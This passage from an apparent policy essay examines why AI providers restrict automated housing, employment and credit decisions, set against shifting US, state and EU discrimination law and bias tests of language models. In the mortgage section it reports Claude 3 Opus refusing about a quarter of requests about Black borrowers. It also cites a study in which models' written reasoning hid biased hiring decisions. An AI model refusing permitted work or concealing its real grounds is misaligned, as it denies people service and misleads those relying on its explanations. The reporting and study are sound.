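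Anthropic's wording supports the European connection. The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have "the authority to change or modify it". In their guidance on Article 22, revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision". Both versions require meaningful involvement, power to change the outcome, and relevant competence. Anthropic's lawyers may have taken these elements from the guidance or from one of the many compliance documents that repeat it.

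Anthropic's exemptions are further evidence that disparate impact was not its main concern. The conditions do not apply when Claude follows a fixed rule without exercising judgment about the person. If a landlord has Claude reject every applicant whose income is less than three times the rent, the housing entry does not require anyone to review the rejections. Yet fixed rules, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement, are the standard target of disparate-impact cases. The landlord could still break the policy, because Anthropic separately prohibits discriminatory practices and requires users to obey the law.

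### What shared wording can show

The strongest evidence of copying is a list of six traits that appears in the same order in the EU AI Act and Anthropic's June 2024 policy. Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, sex life or sexual orientation, and Anthropic's policy prohibits the same thing. The General Data Protection Regulation has a similar list of sensitive data but puts religion before union membership, so the AI Act is the likelier source. American civil rights law is an unlikely source, since the three statutes do not list trade union membership as a protected trait.

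Other companies' policies have similar passages. OpenAI prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons, matching the EU rule and its exceptions. Meta's global terms for its AI assistant had six bans that followed Article 5 until the company removed them in 2026, according to Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. Companies do write European law into policies that apply worldwide, which makes it more likely that the Act also influenced OpenAI's and Anthropic's sector lists. The evidence is weaker for the lists than for the biometric bans.

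China provides an even clearer example of law shaping usage policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content that subverts state power or undermines national unity, and Klyman traced the wording to Chinese regulatory guidance on generative AI. No American statute specifies what an AI provider must put in its usage policy, which may be why the influence of American law is harder to detect.

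Providers also copy one another. Klyman sorted the policies' restrictions into 127 categories and measured how often each pair of developers agreed on whether to include a category. BigCode and BigScience, two research coalitions that use similar licenses, agreed more than 90% of the time. Developers often reuse an entire license, and more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried Meta's Llama 2 license. A ban on housing discrimination could therefore apply to thousands of models because one legal team at Meta included it.

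High agreement can also be misleading, because two developers count as agreeing when neither includes a category. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six restrictions and Together, an American company, had seven. Even if they had none in common, they would have agreed on 114 of the 127 categories, or 90%. The largest developers had longer policies and resembled each other less. Anthropic, with 69 restrictions, agreed with each of several other developers on fewer than 60% of categories. If they had all worked from the same laws, their policies should have been more alike.

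Of the 30 policies, 21 prohibited discrimination and only eight restricted medical advice. Klyman found that Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI also restricted legal and financial advice. Discrimination bans were much more common than these sector rules, but a general ban usually covers hateful content as well as unfair decisions, and developers can write one without consulting fair lending law.

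Anthropic's anti-discrimination clause shows how loosely such bans follow the statutes. It covered "nationality" until at least 2024 and now covers "national origin", the American statutory term. It also includes caste, which none of the three statutes mentions, and leaves out age, marital status and familial status, although its list is not meant to be complete. Social networks have long used similar lists in their hate speech rules, and the clause may be modeled on those rather than on the statutes.

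Meta's clause looks much more like US civil rights law. It addresses discrimination rather than automation, and it puts the three HEC sectors first, listing "employment, employment benefits, credit, housing" before other economic benefits and essential goods and services. The clause was in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* in July 2023, six months after Meta began running the VRS under its federal settlement, and it is still in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The settlement did not cover language models, but the clause probably reflects the four years Meta had spent treating the three sectors as one category.

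Even Meta does not always use the HEC grouping. Its terms for app developers prohibit using Meta's data to decide whether people are eligible for housing, employment, insurance, education, credit, government benefits or immigration status. This list includes all the HEC sectors, but also immigration, which the advertising cases did not involve. Because the terms govern personal data from Meta's platforms, privacy and credit reporting laws are at least as likely a source of the list as those cases.

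### What the providers give as reasons

Providers rarely explain their lists, and none of the policies discussed here attributes its sectors to the three civil rights statutes or to a settlement. Meta, by contrast, credits a settlement for the Special Ad Categories in its advertising rules.

In 2024, Anthropic described its high-risk areas as "vital to public welfare and social equity". "Equity" could refer to discrimination, but the phrase covered medical advice and journalism as well as hiring. Anthropic attributed its 2025 update to user feedback, product changes, "regulatory developments" and its enforcement priorities, but did not identify the regulations or connect them with any particular change. The current policy refers to effects on people's health, legal rights, finances, livelihoods, and access to housing, education or essential services. This reasoning is based on how much each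 person has at stake, and it would apply even in a country with no anti-discrimination law.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* present the list as a way to keep people from losing the ability to make decisions about their own lives, or to get an education and critical services. *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest change as a clarification and gives no legal reason for it. The closest OpenAI comes to a legal reason is a changelog entry from January 29, 2025, about clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws". The EU Act's bans took effect four days later, so they were probably among the laws OpenAI meant.

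Microsoft is the only one of the five that names a law as a reason. It says its 2025 code is "designed to better align with emerging AI regulations" and gives the EU AI Act as its example. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, one of the documents the new code replaced, already required human oversight of decisions affecting someone's legal position, finances or employment opportunities. Compliance with the Act therefore cannot be the whole reason for that rule, though Microsoft may have expected the Act when it wrote the older version.

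Fear of liability is a plausible motive for restricting sectors, though companies have little incentive to advertise it. More than 40 of Klyman's 127 categories concerned content that could be illegal, which he attributes partly to developers' wish to reduce their own liability. He also argues that usage policies shift responsibility to users. Llama's license, for instance, requires users to cover Meta's losses from claims over their use of the model. Fear of liability would explain why a policy covers many regulated sectors at once, but it doesn't point to any particular statute, since a company can fear a malpractice suit as much as a discrimination suit.

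### Anthropic's exemption for favorable decisions

Where the law allows, Anthropic waives human review when Claude makes certain decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting access to a healthcare service, or granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval does not count. If a policyholder claims $3,000, an insurer could let Claude pay the full amount, but a qualified person would have to review a payment of $2,500.

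Anthropic does not waive review of approvals for loans, jobs or rentals, so a bank must review the mortgages Claude approves as well as those it refuses. This is stricter than US credit law, which requires lenders to explain refusals but generally not approvals. If Anthropic had copied the credit statutes, it would probably have exempted approved loans.

Anthropic does not explain the difference. For jobs and rentals, one likely reason is that applicants compete, because a landlord who accepts one tenant turns away the others. This reason does not apply to loans, since a bank can lend to everyone who qualifies. But a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, and approval at 25% interest may not help the borrower.

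Discrimination could be a reason in all three sectors. Suppose a lender's software approves some applicants in seconds and sends the rest to a loan officer. If it instantly approves white applicants more often than Black applicants with the same finances, the Black applicants will wait longer and face more questions. Having a loan officer review every application would remove this difference in treatment, whether or not it changed the final decisions.

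Insurance claims can also be handled at two speeds, but Anthropic allows instant approval for them. In 2022, Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that its automated screening subjected their claims to more scrutiny and delay than white customers' claims. A concern about two-speed treatment would have been a reason to keep human review for claims too.

The exemption better fits the distinction between entitlements and decisions that involve more discretion. An insurer owes a policyholder payment if the claim meets the contract, and an agency owes someone a benefit if they meet the legal criteria. Nobody is owed a particular job, flat or loan, so the employer, landlord or lender has more discretion, and a reviewer has more to check. University admissions also involve discretion, and Anthropic provides no exemption for them either, though none of the three civil rights statutes covers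 them.

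## What providers did when the law changed

Since April 2025, the federal government has been dismantling disparate-impact enforcement. If fear of federal liability keeps housing, employment and credit on providers' lists of restricted sectors, providers should have begun to relax their rules for those sectors. They mostly have not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still require a person to oversee serious decisions in all three. Anthropic has added sectors since 2025, and OpenAI has extended its rule from decisions to actions.

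### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as HUD later quoted it, and directed agencies to review the regulations that impose it. The administration argues that the doctrine presumes discrimination whenever groups fare differently, which pushes businesses to balance their numbers by race. This overstates the presumption, because a gap alone does not win a case, but New Haven's dispute over its firefighters' exam showed that the pressure is real.

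Agencies could change their own regulations and choose which cases to bring, but the order could not repeal a statute or overrule a court. As a result, the law weakened much more in some sectors than in others.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money and is separate from Title VII, on employment. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). On July 24, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that took effect at once, without first asking for public comment, according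 to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofits that care for older people.

Rescission matters more under Title VI than under the other statutes. In 2001, the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private plaintiffs cannot enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to agencies. A patient who believes that a federally funded hospital's triage software disadvantages Black patients must now allege intentional discrimination to bring a Title VI case.

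On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule for housing and leaving the question to the courts. In August, it added a plan to remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations and reopened comments for 60 days, into October. No final rule appears to have followed. HUD says that deleting the rule "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". HUD has also withdrawn guidance documents and decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, written for landlords.

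The CFPB issued its final rule on credit discrimination on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is illegal only if a lender uses it as a proxy for a protected trait with discriminatory intent.

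If a lender's model learns that people who move often repay less reliably, it may reject more Black applicants as a result. Under the old regulation, an examiner could ask the lender to justify using that factor, but now the examiner would need evidence that the lender meant it to stand in for race. Because a model can find such a stand-in without the lender intending it, the CFPB has given up most of its power over the kind of bias that machine learning tends to produce.

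The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued on October 29, 2026 to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit challenging the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. No court appears to have suspended the rule.

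In employment, the EEOC had less room to abandon disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the agency deleted its guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it had earlier cited in support of a job applicant suing Workday.

| Sector | What federal agencies have withdrawn | What can still support a disparate-impact claim |
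|---|---|---|
| Employment | EEOC guidance on AI; the White House is reviewing a plan to drop the four-fifths rule | The text of Title VII, private suits, state law |
| Housing | Some HUD guidance; HUD's rule too, if the proposal becomes final | Supreme Court precedent, private suits, state law |
| Credit | The disparate-impact provisions of Regulation B | State law, or a court that reads ECOA differently from the CFPB |
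| Education and medicine, where federally funded | Title VI disparate-impact regulations | Mainly state law |

### What survives

Intentional discrimination is still illegal in every row of that table. An employer that tells a model to mark down women's résumés violates Title VII, as it would have in 2024.

For housing, the main surviving authority is *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. A Texas nonprofit had accused the state of steering tax credits for affordable housing toward Black neighborhoods and away from white suburbs. The Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but warned lower courts to require plaintiffs to identify a specific policy that caused the disparity. HUD cannot undo that ruling. Several federal appeals courts had accepted such claims before 2015, some before HUD wrote any rule, as the cases in Georgetown Law's *What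 HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* illustrate.

HUD's argument for leaving the question to judges also weakens the CFPB's position. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts must decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency that administers it, so a court hearing a credit case can reject the CFPB's new reading of ECOA. Lenders still have some lasting protection, because ECOA shields a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

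Meanwhile, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

### State laws on automated decisions

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or firing if the effect is to discriminate by a protected trait. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. They may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait. Facebook dropped ZIP code targeting in 2019 because of the same problem.

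California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's job discrimination law to automated hiring systems and treat a company's bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence. From January 1, 2027, businesses must also follow separate privacy regulations that give people notice of automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. These privacy regulations apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so a landlord who properly reviews each output is not covered. None of the three federal civil rights statutes gives human review this legal effect.

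New Jersey adopted disparate-impact regulations in late 2025, as federal agencies were dropping theirs. Lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association called them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation", according to Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*. The association sued in federal court in September 2026, and the case seems to be at an early stage. The association argues that the state pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

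Colorado's legislature scaled back its 2024 AI law, which would have required companies, from June 30, 2026, to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, the governor signed a replacement without the reasonable-care duty or the annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, though xAI's pending case could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

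The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare and government services. A landlord who uses software to rank applicants must notify them beforehand. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the landlord must describe the software's role and explain how to correct wrong data or ask for a human to reconsider. The landlord must provide that reconsideration only as far as is commercially reasonable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies go further and require a person to review the ranking before the landlord uses it.

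The law is looser than those policies in that respect but stricter about simple rules. According to Marmor and colleagues, it covers software that only checks whether an answer falls in an acceptable range. It would probably cover software that rejects every tenant earning less than three times the rent, although Anthropic's policy exempts such software from review.

Colorado's law also gives providers a reason to prohibit using chatbot output in consequential decisions. A chatbot falls outside the law if its acceptable use policy contains that prohibition and nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) included a similar clause in its earlier draft.

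OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do not appear to qualify for the exemption, because they allow such uses after human review. To qualify, Anthropic would have to return to something like its flat ban of 2023 and stop encouraging customers to use Claude for these decisions. It may see little need to, because the law's documentation duties fall only on developers that market, configure or license a tool for consequential decisions. The law also protects developers when customers use a tool in ways it was not intended for.

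A deployer cannot rely on human review as easily. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on October 6, 2026 that presume a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched. A business can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined the information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the draft treats agreement as proof of influence. The objection is fair as a point about causation, but an outsider can hardly tell a careful reviewer from one who approves whatever appears on the screen, so the business is better placed to supply the evidence. The attorney general's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

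Federal officials have tried to stop state laws as well as withdraw their own rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal deregulation, and the order criticized Colorado's by name. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that again singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed. An order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The clearest practical result so far is in Colorado, where a much weaker law followed federal pressure and a company's lawsuit.

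### Two private suits over screening software

Private plaintiffs can sue without an agency's permission, and in two cases they have sued companies that make screening software. *Louis v. SafeRent* was the first to be resolved. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher that would have covered most of the rent. The management company rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She sent references showing years of on-time payments, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

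Louis and other plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's score harmed Black and Hispanic renters by giving too much weight to credit history and ignoring the value of vouchers. In 2023, a federal judge let the main Fair Housing Act claims proceed, although SafeRent was not a landlord. The judge gave final approval to a settlement of about $2.3 million in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years, unless an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs validated a new score.

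As in Meta's 2022 settlement, a software company withheld a tool from part of the housing market. This settlement also shows that private parties can bring about such a restriction. Because it predates the executive order and does not depend on HUD's rule, the federal retreat leaves it intact.

The second case, *Mobley v. Workday*, could affect many more people. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. Some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had sent them, according to HR Dive. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

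On May 16, 2025, 23 days after the executive order, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. In March 2026 she let disparate-impact claims proceed again, as Mealey's' *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reported. Workday sought an immediate appeal on whether federal age law allows job applicants to bring such claims. Lin refused on July 6, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), which also reports that Workday can keep its bias-testing data confidential under attorney-client privilege.

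Lin's ruling of June 22 has the widest implications for AI companies. She held that applicants from other states could sue under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a vendor acting for an employer can also be directly liable for its own part in the hiring, whether or not the employer is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in California. A company that sells a general model is further from the hiring decision than Workday, but a federal repeal would not remove its risk under California law.

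On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these applicants. It also says the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a rejection alone weaker evidence that the AI was responsible, but it does not show that the two groups of employers rejected older applicants at the same rate. The plaintiffs' expert could not compare the rates because Workday's data contains no ages. Lin has set a hearing for March 9, 2027.

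Workday's defense relies heavily on its customers' control of the decision. It told HR Dive that it built its tools around human oversight. A usage policy that requires human review helps a general-purpose provider make the same argument. But Anthropic's condition took effect in June 2024, a month before Lin first accepted the theory that Workday could be an employer's agent, so *Mobley* did not create it.

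### The dates side by side

| Date | Legal change | Provider change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | | Anthropic replaces its bans on housing, employment and credit decisions with conditions |
| December 2024 | | Google's policy now allows supervised decisions in its listed sectors |
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic limits its conditions to consumer-facing uses |
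| October 2025 | California's employment rules take effect | OpenAI requires human review in thirteen areas |
| November 2025 | | Meta opens more automated audience tools to housing, employment and financial advertisers |
| December 2025 | Justice Department drops its Title VI rule; New Jersey's regulations take effect | |
| January 2026 | HUD proposes to delete its rule; Illinois's law takes effect | |
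| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI law | |
| June 2026 | Court supervision of Meta due to end | |
| July 2026 | Regulation B loses disparate impact | |
| November 2026 | | OpenAI keeps its areas and extends the rule to actions |

Anthropic and Google moved from outright bans to allowing supervised use in 2024, while HUD and the CFPB still had disparate-impact rules in force. This was the biggest loosening of provider restrictions, and it came too early for the federal retreat to have caused it.

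Anthropic's September 2025 change fits the hypothesis better, since it came less than five months after the executive order. But the change applied to legal and medical advice as much as to hiring, and Anthropic later reversed it. Anthropic also added public benefits and immigration to its list during the retreat.

Meta's new audience tools are the best evidence that weaker federal enforcement mattered. Meta, the only company under a federal housing settlement, gave housing advertisers more automation seven months after the administration began opposing disparate-impact liability. It also gave the tools to employers and lenders, whom the settlement did not cover. Meta had already been moving other advertisers to automated targeting, so commercial reasons could explain the timing.

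The hypothesis makes its clearest prediction about credit, where federal agencies completed their withdrawal and ECOA gives lenders who rely on the new rule a defense. Housing and employment serve as a rough comparison because court rulings and statutes still support disparate-impact claims there. OpenAI kept its entries for all three sectors when it revised its policy four months after the CFPB's rule took effect. If federal disparate-impact rules had been the main reason for the restrictions, it could have softened the credit entry and left the other two alone.

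### Why the lists held

State law and private lawsuits explain why housing, employment and credit stayed on providers' lists better than federal enforcement does. An employer in Chicago can still be sued for disparate impact over its software under both Illinois law and Title VII, and *Mobley* suggests that the software's supplier could be sued too. But state liability does not explain the rest of the lists. No state law discussed here covers migration, which Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict. Colorado's new law omits legal services, which the 2024 version covered, but OpenAI still had law on its list six months later.

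The EU's AI Act could explain why providers added immigration and public benefits to their lists of restricted sectors, but not why they list housing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. No provider in the comparison removed a sector in response.

Ordinary caution would have the same result as fear of a particular law. HUD adopted its disparate-impact rule in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that a court blocked, restored the original in 2023 and proposed deleting it in 2026. Given these reversals, a lawyer would probably not advise a provider to rewrite a worldwide policy for each administration. The clause also costs a provider very little, because the deployer pays for the loan officer's time. Removing housing from the list might win a few customers, but it would also bring bad publicity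 about AI companies abandoning tenants.

Habit is a weaker explanation, at least if it means that nobody looked at the list. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten the relevant passages since the retreat began, and both chose to keep the sectors. Habit could still play a part in a looser sense, because editing an inherited list is easier than asking whether each item belongs there.

The remaining explanation is sincere concern about harm, which is closest to the reason OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves. It predicts what happened, because losing a home hurts as much after a change in regulation as before. Anthropic's waiver for paying an insurance claim in full also looks like a judgment about who could be hurt. But concern and caution predict nearly the same behavior as long as careful rules lose providers little business. If a provider kept a restriction after the legal risk had gone,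 despite losing a lot of business, that would suggest concern rather than caution, but no provider has faced that choice yet.

### How much a timeline can show

The timeline is evidence against the fairly strong claim that the lists depend on federal agencies enforcing disparate impact. It is much weaker evidence about how the lists began. The industry could have learned from Facebook's 2019 settlement to treat housing, jobs and credit as a group, and kept doing so after the original pressure ended.

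The five companies in the comparison are also not fully independent. They read each other's policies, share law firms and sell in the same markets, so their five unchanged lists amount to fewer than five pieces of evidence. The legal changes overlapped too. In December 2025 alone, the Justice Department dropped its Title VI rule, the president ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, and New Jersey's regulations took effect. A provider that kept its policy unchanged that winter might have ignored all three events, or weighed them and decided that they cancelled out.

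Some providers may react to legal changes only after a delay. Anthropic's policy revisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 came nine and then 15 months apart, and OpenAI's last two came nearly 13 months apart. At that pace, a provider could decide on a policy change in response to the CFPB's July rule and not publish it until well into 2027. A company might also stop enforcing a clause without deleting it, and outsiders would see no change.

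Colorado will soon provide a clearer test, because its exemption depends on specific wording in an acceptable use policy. If providers that have allowed reviewed decisions for years start to prohibit them around January 1, 2027, the law will be the obvious explanation. If they keep their current wording, even an exemption tied to that wording will not have been enough to change it.

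## Controlled tests of model bias inside and outside the listed sectors

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their sector lists by what people stand to lose, so the lists could miss the sectors where models treat people least fairly. Researchers can look for those sectors by asking a model for the same decision twice and changing only who the person appears to be. They have run many such tests since 2023, mostly on hiring and mortgages.

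### A paired test on a language model

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts an experiment on human employers by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies called back applicants with distinctively White names more often, by 1.6 percentage points among applications to the same employer for similar work.

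Gao and colleagues replaced the employers with language models. They took about 6,000 real ads for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

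OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it accepted only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. Its acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named applicants.

The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the gap. The test compares the split among the disagreements with what coin tosses would produce. Subtracting one from the difference of 510, squaring the result and dividing by the 1,396 disagreements gives about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so it cannot plausibly explain a value of 186.

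A statistically significant gap can still be fairly small by legal standards. Under the four-fifths rule, a gap of 2.12 percentage points would count as evidence of adverse impact only if the model accepted fewer than about 10.6% of White-named applicants. But an applicant who could show that the name changed the model's answer might not need the rule, because treating otherwise identical people differently by race looks like disparate treatment.

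### Résumé screening

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 13 models released since the start of 2024, and none significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 had also favored men, by 1.9 points, but most of the later models favored women. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the widest gap by sex, at 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

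The researchers suggest that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behavior after its initial training, first overcorrected the bias and later moved models toward neutrality. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023. Anthropic's own tests that year found that Claude 2.0 already favored women and non-white people, so the difference may be due to the company as much as the model's generation.

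A test of race alone can also hide differences within a racial group. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an OpenAI model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. A single average for Black men and Black women could have hidden both results.

Results can also depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. On average, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

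However, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When the researchers used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer could therefore use models that invite slightly more women to interview but suggest paying them slightly less.

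Models that show little bias in simple tests can show more when prompts include realistic detail. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet résumés that differed in signals of race or sex, along with an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias when the prompts were short. When the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

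The models also picked up race from less obvious clues. Adding membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, could change the result. The models' written reasoning gave neutral grounds for the biased decisions, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias.

Some hiring software ranks résumés by how closely their text matches a job description, without asking a chatbot. Wilson, Sim and colleagues simulated this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, using three models that convert text into numbers. When White and Black men competed, White men took about 83% of the top places. This effect is far larger than GPT-3.5's 2 points, but the résumés also signaled race more strongly, through membership of ethnic and student associations as well as names.

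AI models used in hiring can favor Black or White applicants, depending on the model. Title VII prohibits both racial preferences, so an employer cannot defend itself by showing that a newer model has a different bias from older ones.

### Mortgage decisions

The mortgage results are more consistent. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real loan applications, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. When the application described the borrower as Black rather than white, the model's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower and its recommended interest rate was about 0.35 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated that describing an applicant as Black lowered the chance of approval as much as a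 120-point drop in credit score would for a white applicant.

The gap was wider for riskier borrowers. A Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000 would have paid about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white borrower.

Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly showed the same pattern, and all eight recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white borrower but only 74% of those about a Black one, and its refusals were often on the grounds that race should not be considered. A lender using the model would have given Black applicants fewer answers because of this safeguard against discrimination.

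The law bars lenders from considering an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with names instead. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised interest rates by 0.1 percentage points. Cities with large Black populations had a smaller effect on rates and no clear effect on approvals. The 8.5-point gap therefore shows how a model reacts to information that a lender should never give it, while the gap from names is closer to what an applicant might face.

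Neighborhood can matter much more in smaller models. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, started with 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They copied each one but placed the home in a mostly white area of the same city with a similar income level. The prompt gave the minority share of the area's population but never the applicant's race.

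Three of the four models rejected the minority-area version of an application significantly more often than the white-area version. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the white-area copies. The fourth model, from the French company Mistral, rejected the two versions at almost the same rate. But it gave more reasons when it turned down the minority-area version, and applicants use those reasons to decide what to fix.

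The 20-point gap probably overstates what a typical applicant would face. The models were small, and the researchers explicitly stated the minority share of each area. Real lenders had also rejected every application, and Bowen and colleagues had found more bias against weaker applicants. Still, judging borrowers by the racial make-up of their area resembles redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighborhoods, which the Fair Housing Act was meant to end.

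### Housing recommendations

Fair housing groups have long used paired tests on real estate agents, sending them buyers who are alike except for race and comparing the homes each buyer is shown. Directing buyers toward neighborhoods that match their race is called steering, and it violates the Fair Housing Act. A chatbot can also steer people who ask it where to live.

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes a 2024 audit, the first to test GPT-4 for steering, which found that the model's recommendations varied with the user's race. When users did not mention race, the recommendations most resembled those for white users.

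This kind of harm is hard to restrict through a usage policy. Clauses on approving or ranking tenants cover landlords' decisions, so they would not apply to a house-hunter who asks for suggestions, and no reviewer sees the answer before the user does.

### Anthropic's test of 70 kinds of decision

Most of these tests cover one sector, but Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions. The decisions included mortgages, rental applications and job offers, as well as visas, organ transplants, parole, refunds and figure-skating scores. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the researchers varied the person's age, sex and race to produce 9,450 prompts.

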